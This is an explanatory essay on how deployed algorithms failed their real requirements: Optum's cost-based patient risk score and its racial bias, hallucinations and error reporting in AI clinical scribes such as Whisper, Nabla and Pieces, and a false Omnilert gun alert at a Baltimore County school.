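A score is calibrated across two groups for some quantity Y if people with the same score R have the same average Y, whichever group they belong to:

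E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White]

A score can pass this test for one choice of Y and fail it for another. Obermeyer and colleagues had the inputs, the scores, the label and separate health records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. They compared costs and active chronic conditions.

| At the same risk score | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Cost that year, median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
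| Cost that year, top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions, 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The score was close to calibrated for cost. Care for Black patients cost 3% to 4% more than care for White patients with the same score, a small error compared with the 26% difference in chronic conditions.

A count of conditions is crude, since it treats an underactive thyroid and failing kidneys as equal, but laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score. They had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. The researchers used results from earlier medical studies to estimate that the gap in blood pressure alone corresponded to a 7.6% difference in mortality, and the gap in blood sugar to a 30% difference.

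The explanation was the same as in the Alice and Beth example. Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, or $1,144 less when the researchers held the specific illnesses constant. They had fewer inpatient operations and specialist visits, but more emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of coverage can't explain the difference. The researchers suggest other barriers, such as transport, work and child care, as well as distrust of the health system and differences in how doctors treat Black patients, but their data don't show how much each contributed.

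The shortfall in spending on Black patients appears only when they are compared with equally sick white patients. Comparing average bills would have hidden it, because Black patients in the sample cost more overall ($8,442 a year against $7,540) but also had more active illnesses (1.9 against 1.2).

### What the 46.5% means

The study's most quoted result is that removing the bias would raise the Black share of patients above the automatic threshold from 17.7% to 46.5%. The abstract describes this figure as the percentage of Black patients receiving additional help, which sounds as though nearly half of all Black patients would get into the programme.

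To get it, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a series of swaps. They took a White patient just above the 97th percentile and a Black patient just below it, and swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally healthy.

The result is a good measure of how far the list was from treating equally sick people alike, but it does not predict what a better algorithm would achieve. The swaps used the illnesses that patients turned out to have that year, which no one could have known in advance. They also replaced healthier White patients only with sicker Black patients, never with sicker White ones.

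### Changing the label

A separate experiment shows more realistically what a developer could do. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the label. One predicted total cost, one predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted the number of active chronic conditions. They then used the third of the data they had kept out of training to examine the top 3% of patients under each model.

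| Label | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of avoidable costs | Share of chronic conditions | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the Black share of the top group, from 14.1%. This starting point is lower than the commercial model's 17.7% because the researchers trained their cost model on one hospital's patients, while the commercial model used national data. The patients selected by the chronic-conditions model accounted for about 40% more of the chronic illness and about a quarter less of the spending than those selected by the researchers' cost model.

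Total cost was a questionable label even for a hospital that cares mainly about saving money. The programmes save money mostly by preventing medical crises, and they increase some other costs, such as primary care, so avoidable cost matters more financially than total cost. The chronic-conditions model captured a quarter less total spending than the total-cost model, but almost as much avoidable cost. The model trained on avoidable cost captured the most avoidable cost, and its top group was 21% Black.

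The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients across the country. By one measure of the bias, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then kept the inputs and the training process but changed the label to an index combining predicted health with predicted cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

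This is strong evidence that the label caused most of the problem, because only the label changed. It is weaker evidence that the new model would have directed care to the right people, because a model trained partly to predict health should do better on a measure of health. The test also didn't follow any patients into a programme to see whether they benefited. In 2019 the researchers and the manufacturer hoped to include improvements in a future version. Optum had not said whether it would adopt them, according to the trade press report *Population health tools may exacerbate health disparities* (2019).

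### The model or the way hospitals used it

An Optum spokesman defended the model, saying the researchers had confirmed that it was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". In a statement quoted in Morse's *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*, the company called both the hospital's use of the model and the researchers' conclusions misleading. It said that cost was meant to be one of many pieces of information, and that the most important was the doctor's knowledge of the patient.

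On 25 October 2019, New York's financial services superintendent and health commissioner wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive, telling the company to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it. Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* quotes their letter as calling the results "unlawful in New York", whether or not anyone intended them. This was an allegation, and the regulators don't appear to have published any outcome.

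Some evidence supports Optum's view that the harm depended on the buyer. Partners HealthCare, a Boston health system, tested the algorithm and mapped the patients with high scores, many of whom lived in wealthy neighbourhoods. Christine Vogeli, who worked there and co-authored the study, told the trade press that this made her team uncomfortable using the score alone. Partners added information about chronic conditions, missed appointments and emergency visits, and let primary care doctors decide whom to enrol. Only about 15% of the candidates were listed because of the score alone. In 2019 Partners replaced the score with a tool based only on chronic conditions.

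Optum's argument relies on doctors to correct for what the score lacks, but the study found that doctors at this hospital mostly didn't. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference was well within chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have raised the share to 26.9%. Doctors also considered only the patients the programme referred to them, so they couldn't easily enrol someone with a score below the 55th percentile.

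Accounts of the product's purpose also conflict. Optum said the model was meant to predict cost. Obermeyer and colleagues say the algorithm's stated goal was to predict complex health needs in order to target care, and the trade press reported that Optum marketed Impact Pro as a way to find the people who would benefit most from care programmes. If that is right, the company was selling a prediction of cost as a prediction of health needs. A hospital could have checked whether it was good enough for that use, as Partners did with a map. But the manufacturer was better placed to check, since it reproduced the bias in its own national data as soon as someone asked.

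Testing in the wider industry wouldn't have caught the problem. The Society of Actuaries had compared ten widely used algorithms, including this one, by how accurately they predicted cost. Any of them could have predicted cost perfectly and still passed over Beth.

### Newer evidence, and the trouble with replacement labels

Some care-management algorithms still predicted cost after 2019, but it is unclear how common this remains. According to *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, which revisited the case in 2024, such algorithms are often designed to predict future spending. Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, still use the 2019 estimate of 200 million people, which suggests that nobody has published a better count.

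Modenesi and colleagues also re-examined the original score, using artificial patient records that the 2019 researchers had generated from the real ones and released. They converted each score into a predicted number of chronic conditions. The predictions averaged 1.35 conditions, close to the actual 1.36, because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. The score predicted 0.78 too few conditions for patients with high blood pressure and many earlier diagnoses, who made up about a third of the records, and too many for everyone else.

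That sicker third contained 49% of the Black patients' records and 33% of the White patients'. This explains part of the racial gap, because the cost label led the score to underestimate very sick people of both races, and Black patients were more likely to be very sick. A comparison by race alone can obscure the error for sick White patients. A gap also remained between Black and White patients within that third. A model trained on chronic conditions had no detectable average error in any group. These results come from artificial data, and hospitals never used the score to predict a number of conditions, so the pattern matters more than the exact figures.

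Chronic conditions, when used as a label, leave out undiagnosed illness, as Epic's billing codes do. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) attributes underdiagnosis in medical data to poor care and barriers to access. If Beth has missed the appointment at which a doctor would have found her kidney disease, her record lists three conditions and Alice's lists four. Black patients in the 2019 study had fewer outpatient visits than White patients (4.3 a year against 4.9) despite being sicker. The true gap in health may therefore have been larger than the study measured, and a model trained on diagnoses would probably still miss some of it.

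The choice of inputs can cause a similar problem. Past spending reflects both how sick someone is and how easily they get care. If the label is future spending, all of this information improves the prediction, but only the information about sickness helps to find people in need. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* uses this case to examine how the choice of inputs affects which patients a model identifies.

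Developers can compare labels with little data before they commit to one. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, published in 2025, tested a method for this on the same kind of data, with total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions as the candidate labels. It used 1,024 patient records, half from Black patients and half from White patients, and reports that samples this small were enough to identify the least biased label. But the method can only choose among the labels that someone proposes, and none of these three measures how much a patient would gain from having a nurse, which is what the hospital originally wanted to know.

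### A met specification and a failed requirement

In the terms of the first section, the specification was to rank patients by future cost, and the requirement was to give scarce places to the patients with the greatest health needs. The model met the specification, and by Optum's account this was exactly what the company had set out to build. If the researchers' account of the stated goal is right, the model violated the requirement, and the evidence for the violation is unusually good because the manufacturer reproduced the result.

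Using cost to measure illness relied on a false domain assumption, that people with equal needs generate equal costs. Nobody appears to have tested this assumption where the algorithm would be used before deploying it, although researchers had known for at least two decades that the US health system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients. Google Flu Trends had a related weakness because it used doctor visits for flu-like symptoms as a proxy for flu.

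There also seems to have been no requirement that equally sick patients have an equal chance of a place whatever their race. No public document from before the study lists this as something to measure. The developer left race out of the inputs, so someone had probably thought about discrimination, but this only restricted the information the model used. To find out whether the programme treated Black and White patients alike, someone had to include race in the analysis and compare the two groups' health at the same score.

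## Language models that write clinical notes and summaries

The sepsis and care-management models scored patients. Hospitals and clinics now also use language models, which generate text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, to write parts of the medical record. A wrong sentence in a record can mislead every doctor who reads it later, and it can also become an input or a label for models like those two.

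Doctors have good reason to want help with their notes. US physicians spend about two hours on electronic records for every hour with patients, according to *Beyond Time Saved*, a 2026 paper on evaluating note-writing tools. In *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025) cite a directory that listed more than 88 AI scribes in August 2025, up from 40 sixteen months earlier.

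### From the conversation to the signed note

An AI scribe drafts a clinical note from a recording of the consultation. A speech-recognition model transcribes the recording, and a language model condenses the transcript into a structured note covering what the patient reported, what the doctor found, the assessment and the plan. The doctor edits and signs the draft, which then becomes part of the patient's record. Some products instead summarise what is already in a hospital's electronic records.

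The two software steps, transcription and note-writing, have different aims. *For the record*, a 2026 review of the technology, points out that a transcript should be faithful to what people said, while a note requires judgment about what is relevant and what the writer can safely leave out.

Suppose a patient says she stopped taking her blood pressure tablets a month ago because they made her dizzy. The speech recogniser could miss the word "stopped", or invent a sentence during the silence while the doctor examines her. The language model could leave out the dizziness, or write "no chest pain" although nobody mentioned it. The doctor could then sign the note without noticing the errors.

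AI scribes can copy an interpreter's mistakes into the clinical note. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* describes simulated visits in which an interpreter made 20 mistakes. One scribe carried 11 of them into its notes and another carried 12. Of the ten mistakes in interpreting the patient's words, the first scribe carried over eight and the second all ten. The sample is tiny, but a doctor who doesn't speak the patient's language would have little chance of catching such mistakes on review.

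### Whisper and the sentences nobody spoke

OpenAI released Whisper, a speech-recognition model, in September 2022. It transcribed most speech very accurately but sometimes added whole sentences that were not in the recording. Practitioners call this invented output hallucination.

Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Careless Whisper*, measured how often this happened. They used nearly 40 hours of interviews with 437 people from AphasiaBank, a research archive of recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. They cut the interviews into 13,140 segments of about one sentence each and ran each segment through Whisper twice, in April and May 2023. Invented text tended to change between runs, so the researchers looked for segments where the two transcripts differed and contained more words than the speaker had said, then checked these by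 hand.

The researchers confirmed invented text in 187 segments, or 1.4%. This is probably an undercount, because the method misses any invented text that was the same in both runs. Across the two runs, 312 transcripts contained invented text, and the researchers judged 38% of those harmful. The categories of harm were violent or demeaning content (19%), false associations such as made-up names or illnesses (13%), and false authority, such as a made-up web address (8%). Some transcripts fell into more than one category.

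The 38% is not an estimate of harm to patients, though. The speakers were retelling Cinderella and describing pictures, and "Thank you for watching!" counted as false authority. A doctor would spot that in a note immediately. An invented drug would be harder to spot, and the researchers found one of those too, "hyperactivated antibiotics", according to Burke and Schellmann (2024), in *OpenAI's transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say*, an Associated Press investigation. (Hilke Schellmann also co-authored the Whisper study, so the two are not independent.)

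The investigation also includes much higher figures from other users. One researcher found invented text in eight of every ten transcripts of public meetings. Most of the difference between this figure and 1.4% could come from counting whole transcripts rather than segments, which lasted ten seconds on average in the AphasiaBank data. If each segment independently had a 1.4% chance of containing invented text, a 19-minute recording would have about an 80% chance of containing some.

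Koenecke and colleagues suspected that pauses were part of the cause, because the model has only background noise to work from during a pause. Invented text appeared in 1.7% of segments from people with aphasia and 1.2% of segments from the control group. On average, 41% of a segment from someone with aphasia contained little or no speech, compared with 15% in the control group. But within each group, this share differed little between segments with invented text and the rest. Among people with aphasia, it was 42.4% in segments with invented text and 40.6% in the others.

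Their regression gives a better idea of the size of the effect. It estimates a coefficient of 0.951 for the share of a segment without speech, so an increase from 15% to 41% multiplies the odds of invented text by

e^(0.951 × 0.26) ≈ 1.3

Ten extra spoken words multiply the odds by about 1.75. Pauses raise the risk but are far from a full explanation. They still matter in a clinic, where a doctor may stop talking to listen to a patient's chest and some patients have had strokes.

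OpenAI updated Whisper in late 2023. When the researchers repeated the test that December, only 12 of the 187 segments still produced invented text, an improvement on the spring, when 312 of the 374 transcripts of those segments had contained some. Speech services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies produced nothing comparable on the same segments. But the researchers had chosen those segments because Whisper failed on them, so the other services may have invented text elsewhere.

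The problem has not gone away. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 test by Barański and colleagues in which a later version, Whisper large-v3, produced text for 40.3% of recordings that contained no speech at all. The standard accuracy measure cannot capture this failure:

word error rate = (words substituted + words deleted + words inserted) / words actually spoken

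Word error rate divides the number of transcription errors by the number of words spoken, so it is undefined for a silent recording. One invented sentence barely changes the rate in a long recording of ordinary speech, whatever the sentence claims about the patient.

### A medical product that deleted the recording

OpenAI advised against using Whisper in "high-risk domains" and in decisions where errors could seriously affect the outcome. Nabla, a French and American company, nevertheless built a medical transcription tool on it. By October 2024, more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using Nabla's product, and the company estimated that the tool had transcribed seven million visits.

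The 1.4% figure does not apply to Nabla's product, which used a modified version of Whisper. In response to the criticism, Nabla said it had spent three years and $5 million collecting and annotating 7,000 hours of medical audio, which it used to train this version and suppress hallucinations. The training may well have worked, but outsiders cannot check the tool's output against recordings of the visits because the tool erases the original audio. Nabla's chief technology officer, Martin Raison, told the Associated Press that it does this for "data safety reasons".

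Deleting the audio removes the only direct evidence of what people said. William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, told Burke and Schellmann, "You can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth." If the speech recogniser invents a symptom and the language model copies it into the note, the note will match the transcript, so comparing the two won't reveal the error. Koenecke and colleagues found invented text by running the same audio twice and comparing the results with human transcripts, and neither is possible without the audio. The note can then be checked only against the doctor's and patient's memories.

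The company's reason has some merit, because recordings of medical visits are extremely private and the theft of an archive of them could do great harm. A California legislator told the same reporters that she had refused to let a health network share her child's consultation audio with technology companies. Keeping every recording forever would be a bad solution, but a clinic could keep the audio until the doctor has signed the note and ask some patients to consent to longer storage so that auditors have a sample to check.

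### Pieces Technologies and one error in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a company in Dallas, sells software that summarises hospital patients' conditions and treatment from their electronic records. At least four major Texas hospitals were sending the company patient data in real time. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000.

In September 2024 the Texas Attorney General announced a settlement with the company. *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation* (2024) alleges that this figure and similar ones were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals. The case fell under the state's deceptive trade practices law, not the rules for clearing medical devices.

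The error rate that Pieces advertised counted only errors that ranked as "severe" in a classification the company had developed itself, so a summary could contain several mistakes without adding to the rate. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* quotes the settlement's broader definition of hallucination, which covers any output that is "incorrect or misleading". In a statement published in Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024), the company replied that no industry-wide classification existed for hallucinations in summaries of hospital stays, and that its own had taken several years to build.

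The attorney general's announcement does not specify whether the 100,000 refers to summaries, sentences or something else. Pieces Technologies had earlier advertised a severe hallucination rate of less than 0.1%, which it guaranteed in its contracts. That limit is 100 times higher than one in 100,000, so the product may have improved, or the company may have changed what it counted.

A rate this low is also hard to demonstrate. If severe errors occur at a rate p, the probability of finding none in n checked items is (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident that p is below 1 in 100,000, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 items and find no severe errors. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that Pieces had generated 5.4 million summaries, which is enough for such a check. But someone still has to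 compare each checked item with the patient's record and recognise the errors.

For five years, the settlement requires Pieces to explain any accuracy figure in its marketing. According to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General's Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024), the company must disclose what the metric means and how it calculated the result, unless an independent auditor's findings support the claim. It must also tell customers about harms and misuses that it knows about or reasonably could, according to Rangel's *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation* (2024).

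Pieces paid no penalty and denied wrongdoing. It said that its rate was accurate, that the agreement did not mention product safety, and that the attorney general's press release had misrepresented the agreement. The settlement did not establish the true rate.

### Errors in newer scribes

Draper and colleagues tested seven commercial scribes between August 2024 and January 2025. Actors performed eight consultations in a mock clinic, and each product received the same recordings. The researchers compared the notes with human-checked transcripts, and four doctors rated the severity of each error from 1 to 5.

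An omission was a clinical detail from the conversation that was missing from the note. An inaccuracy contradicted the conversation, and a hallucination had no basis in it. In the table, "serious" means an average rating of at least 4, and the last column is the product of the previous two.

| Type of error | Share of all errors | Share of this type that was serious | Serious errors of this type per 100 errors of any type |
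|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 83.8% | 5.3% | 4.4 |
| Inaccuracy | 8.3% | 17.6% | 1.5 |
| Hallucination | 7.8% | 18.8% | 1.5 |

A hallucination was more than three times as likely to be serious as an omission. One product recorded a non-smoker as a pipe smoker, and four products added a diagnosis that the clinician had not proposed. But omissions were so common that they made up 60% of the serious errors, so a vendor that advertises only a hallucination rate leaves out most of the serious errors.

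Every product made errors, although some were much better than others. Errors also varied by type of visit, with a median of zero for a headache with a clear diagnosis and five for a rash with an uncertain one. Eight acted consultations cannot give a reliable error rate for a real clinic. The researchers also did not test notes written by doctors, so the results don't show whether the scribes were worse than doctors.

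In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) evaluated a larger set of notes, written by their own system in 18 configurations. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that clinicians in the study examined 12,999 sentences and found a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%. They considered 44% of the hallucinations significant, meaning they could affect diagnosis or treatment. If the hallucination rate is per sentence, that is roughly 650 significant hallucinations per 100,000 sentences.

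This 650 cannot fairly be compared with Pieces' figure of less than 1, because the two systems do different jobs, "significant" is probably a lower threshold than "severe", and the 18 configurations included experimental ones. *Beyond human ears*, a 2025 commentary, describes the same difficulty in comparing results across the field, because some studies count only factual inaccuracies as hallucinations and others also count omissions.

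### Benefits, and the time it takes to check

The best evidence that scribes help doctors is about how hard the work feels. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a 2026 meta-analysis, describes a randomized trial by Lukac and colleagues in which 238 outpatient physicians used Nabla, DAX Copilot, or no scribe. Task-load scores fell by 31.7 points with Nabla and 39.9 with DAX Copilot. In a larger before-and-after study, *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, the share of clinicians reporting burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days. That study had no control group, so some of the drop may have had other causes.

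The evidence on time savings is weaker. The meta-analysis estimates that documentation time changed by −0.24 standard deviations, but the 95% confidence interval, from −1.10 to 0.61, is compatible with a large reduction, no change or a moderate increase. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, a simulation published in 2026, documentation fell from 36.3% of the encounter to 11.2%, but encounters were not significantly shorter, partly because clinicians spent time reviewing and editing the drafts.

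Doctors are supposed to catch errors by reviewing each draft, but reviewing takes up some of the time the tool is meant to save. A doctor can finish faster by reading less carefully, and a tired doctor has little reason to read every line when drafts are nearly always right. Omissions are especially easy to miss because nothing on the page is wrong. If a draft leaves out a patient's dizziness, the doctor will notice only by remembering that she mentioned it.

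Studies that ask doctors to rate drafts do not measure how well this safeguard works. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, a 2026 pilot, physicians checked a sample of their own drafts for accidental inclusions, omissions, hallucinations and bias. They could report only the errors they noticed, and they were looking because the researchers had asked them to.

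A hospital trial at Stanford has a similar limitation. The tool drafted summaries of hospital stays, and doctors were free to ignore it. epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026) reports that doctors used its text in the final note in 57% of 384 discharges. Stanford (2026) reports that feedback on 100 of the summaries revealed some omissions. This voluntary use is good evidence that doctors found the tool helpful, but weaker evidence that they caught its mistakes. To measure how often they did, researchers would have to compare signed notes with the recordings, or plant known errors in drafts and count how many remain in the signed notes. Schools that have people review weapon alerts need a similar test of the reviewers.

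Software can do some of the checking. Abridge, another scribe company, describes a system that detects unsupported claims and revises them before the clinician sees the draft, which could leave fewer errors for the clinician to catch. However, a check that relies on the transcript would not detect anything the speech recogniser had invented.

### Faithfulness, measurement, evidence and review

A clinical note has to be faithful to the encounter. Whisper violated this requirement in the 2023 tests, and all seven scribes violated it at least occasionally in the mock clinic. No one has publicly verified that Nabla's product meets it in real visits. OpenAI's advice to keep Whisper out of high-risk settings relied on the domain assumption that users would follow it, which was already false by 2024. No public document from these vendors sets a tolerable rate of omissions, so that part of the requirement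 appears to be missing.

Pieces set a requirement about errors by advertising an error rate. The state alleged that the rate was inaccurate, and the company denied it. Neither published measurements that would settle the dispute, so the requirement is unverified. To test it, a hospital would need to know the rate's unit, the definition of "severe", and who checked for errors.

Nabla prioritized data safety and appears to have had no requirement that its product keep the audio as evidence. These two needs conflict, but with a written requirement, someone would at least have had to decide how long to keep the audio and who could hear it.

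Nabla required clinicians to edit and approve every note. It could confirm from its logs that they approved the notes, but no one has verified that they caught the errors. The company told the Associated Press that the approval step might change. Before dropping that step, Nabla would need to use recordings of some real visits to measure how often unreviewed drafts are wrong.

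## Weapon detection in schools: Omnilert cameras and Evolv scanners

On 20 October 2025, the people reviewing a gun alert at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, recognized that it was false and cancelled it within two minutes. Police still arrived 17 minutes later, drew guns on four students, including one who had been eating a bag of Doritos, and handcuffed them.

The alert came from Omnilert, a Virginia company whose software looks for guns in security camera footage. Other schools use scanners from Evolv, a Massachusetts company, to check students for weapons as they walk in. Both products raise many false alarms, and students at two schools have attacked classmates with weapons that the products did not detect.

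### Cameras and gates

Omnilert's software runs on a school's existing cameras. According to *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026), it searches the footage for objects that look like firearms and estimates how likely each one is to be a threat. If the estimate passes a threshold, Omnilert's monitoring staff look at the image and either discard it or forward it to the customer with video and an enlarged picture. In Baltimore County, the school district's safety office then reviews the alert. Its staff can validate it and call the police, or cancel it, which should end the response.

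Baltimore County Public Schools introduced the software in 2023 and had it running in all 165 schools by spring 2024. The district says the software covers more than 7,000 cameras, while a later state investigation counted 9,500. The Baltimore Banner reports that the current three-year contract costs $2.6 million.

A camera can't detect a gun under a coat or around a corner. The Maryland Center for School Safety's *Study on Detecting Deadly Weapons in Public Middle and High Schools* (2025) surveyed all 24 school systems in the state and found that four used this kind of camera software, typically on only some of a school's cameras. Licences cost $100 to $300 per camera each year, so a district can save money by leaving some cameras out.

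Scanners at the entrance can find hidden weapons too. Three Maryland school systems used walk-through scanners with AI, the type of product that Evolv sells. These detect metal and combine the signal with camera images to judge an object's shape, composition and location. If the software detects a possible weapon, a red box on a screen shows staff where to search. Schools can adjust the scanner's sensitivity, which, according to the study, affects whether it finds weapons, especially small knives. A higher setting should catch more knives but also stop more students with laptops, the same trade-off as with the sepsis model's threshold.

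According to the study, none of these systems is completely accurate, so a person has to check every alert. At Kenwood, people checked the alert twice.

### Nineteen minutes at Kenwood High School

Most of the times in the table come from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update*. The first time and the 7:21 dispatch come from the students' later lawsuit, as reported in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police*.

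| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6:30 p.m. | Four students wait outside the school for a ride home after football practice |
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues an alert |
| 7:05 to 7:06 p.m. | Two district safety officials and a police sergeant review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school |
| 7:21 p.m. | Police dispatch officers to the school |
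| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives |

The students allege that the software gave a 90% probability that one of them, 16-year-old Taki Allen, had a gun. Omnilert's monitoring staff looked at the image and forwarded it. Three officials then reviewed it and recognised a bag of chips, and everyone who had received the alert was automatically notified that it had been cancelled.

More than ten minutes later, according to the lawsuit, the principal opened the original alert, took a screenshot of Allen and sent it to the resource officer. School hours were over, so the resource officer called the local police precinct. The first officer to reach Kenwood was responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon", although the district's reviewers had already decided that there was no weapon.

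At least six police cars came. Officers ordered the students to their knees, handcuffed them, searched them and found nothing. According to WMAR-2 News, the lawsuit also alleges that the officers had the picture of Allen with the chips but did not look at it before drawing their guns.

The cancellation notice went out through Omnilert's system, while the principal's report passed from person to person by message and phone, with no connection between the two channels. Ten police employees were among those who received the alert, and the students' lawyer asked why none of them had told the officers heading to the school that it was a false alarm.

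### What the Inspector General found

Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated after receiving complaints about the system and reported in November 2025. The Baltimore Banner describes the findings in detail. Fifteen people had received the Kenwood alert, five from the school system and ten from the police.

The principal got the alert as a text message, followed a link to the video, paused it and enlarged the picture. To explain her mistake, the investigators wrote that zooming in on a phone screen "could cause the user to overlook the cancellation text message". She told them that she noticed the cancellation only after she had watched the video, tried to reach safety staff and spoken with police, who had by then cleared the school grounds.

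The district said it had trained principals in person before switching the system on, but it could not produce attendance records. Investigators found that the district had held only a few meetings about the alerts and had given no individual training. The Banner's account supports only the claim that nobody could show the principal had been trained on the tool. Bureau of AI's blog post *Canceled AI Gun Alert Still Brought Armed Police* goes further and says she apparently never had any training on it.

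It is also unclear how well staff understood the rules. The district said in its update that principals receive alerts only "for awareness purposes" and should take any concerns to senior district staff. But an early account on the website of FOP Lodge 4, a police union branch, said the principal followed protocol by telling the resource officer. If people could disagree afterwards about what the protocol was, it was probably not clear enough to rely on in an emergency.

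The Inspector General recommended that the district:

- review how many people receive alerts
- have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, so that everyone sees an alert in the same format
- train senior school staff and police on the alert protocol twice a year.

The district accepted these recommendations and said it had retrained all administrators and its police partners that November. The app should help prevent another overlooked text message. But the Inspector General also found that the district loses control of alert notifications once the police are involved, according to WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*. Training will do little about that unless a police dispatcher can quickly check whether an alert is still open.

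### Where the accounts conflict

Accounts of what caused the false alert differ. An Omnilert spokesperson said that the lighting on the Doritos bag and other problems with the image made the bag look like a gun. The Inspector General wrote that the system had not detected a chip bag as a threat, and attributed the alert to the position and angle of the student's hand, which held an unidentified object near his hip or pocket. Matthews reports that the investigators also mentioned how the object reflected light. When police showed Allen the image, he disagreed that it looked like a gun.

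These explanations may all be partly right, since the software responds to the whole image. The difference between them still matters to a school that wants to prevent another false alert. The district had told people not to bring objects that look like weapons onto campus, but that won't help if the software reacts to an ordinary object because of how someone is holding it.

A more serious disagreement concerns the principal. The district and the Inspector General say she missed the cancellation, but the students' lawyer told WMAR-2 News that she overrode it. According to IBTimes UK, the complaint alleges only that she did not acknowledge the notice, which could be true even if she never saw it. Her account is self-serving, but the investigators' finding about phone screens makes it plausible. If she missed the notice, the district should redesign the display. If she ignored it, the district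 should make clear who has the authority to call the police.

Reports differ even on the order of events. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system that mistook Doritos bag* puts the cancellation after the search. This is probably a mistake, because the district and the students both put it before police arrived, though they agree on little else.

### "The system operated as designed"

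Omnilert first responded that "the system operated as designed", according to CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*. The system had detected a possible threat, sent it to people for review, and recorded the event as resolved. The superintendent of schools also defended it, saying the program was supposed to raise an alert so that humans could take a look.

As a claim about the software's specification, this is reasonable. The system had to flag objects that looked like guns and pass them to reviewers, and it did. But parents and students needed something more, that police would not hold anyone at gunpoint over an alert that reviewers had already cancelled. The software could not secure this requirement alone. It depended on what people did with the alert, and there were three ways they could have prevented the armed response:

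- The principal could have checked whether the alert was still active.
- The school could have left all calls to the police about alerts to the safety office.
- The police could have checked with the safety office before sending officers.

Any one of these would probably have been enough, and none of them happened.

The phrase "as designed" also leaves out the design decision about who would receive alerts and when. According to the lawsuit, the district had set the system to notify administrators and police as soon as Omnilert's staff approved an image, before the district's own reviewers had made a decision. The district could instead have sent new alerts only to its reviewers and notified everyone else once they validated one, in which case the principal at Kenwood would never have received the picture.

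If the gun is real, that arrangement could delay locking the doors by two minutes. A district could keep most of the benefit of an early warning by telling principals to lock the doors when they get an unreviewed alert, but to leave calling the police to the safety office unless nobody there answers. Locking the doors over a bag of chips is a nuisance, but much less dangerous than sending armed officers to confront a teenager.

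Omnilert's own reviewers also erred, approving an image that the district's reviewers dismissed within two minutes. A Florida middle school went into lockdown after software from ZeroEyes, a competitor, flagged a student's clarinet as a gun. ZeroEyes analysts also check images before sending alerts, and Jacobs, in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet*, notes that this human check had apparently failed too.

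### How many alerts were false?

The Inspector General found that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects that the software first flagged. Of the alerts that reached the district between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required notifying the police. So for every 10,000 objects flagged, about 400 reached the district and fewer than four required notifying the police.

The students' lawsuit describes these results as a false positive rate of more than 99%, according to WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response*. Matthews points out that this is not quite what the Inspector General found, since some alerts involved replica guns or other objects that deserved a closer look. Whether a replica counts as a true alert depends on what the school wants to detect. If it wants to detect guns that call for a police response,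 the positive predictive value was below 1%.

A figure this low can occur even if the software is not unusually bad at recognising guns, because real guns very rarely appear in front of school cameras. The base-rate formula from the first section predicts that false alerts will then far outnumber true ones. The students' lawyer claims that the district gets 12 false positives a day. Across 9,500 cameras, that would be only about one per camera every 26 months.

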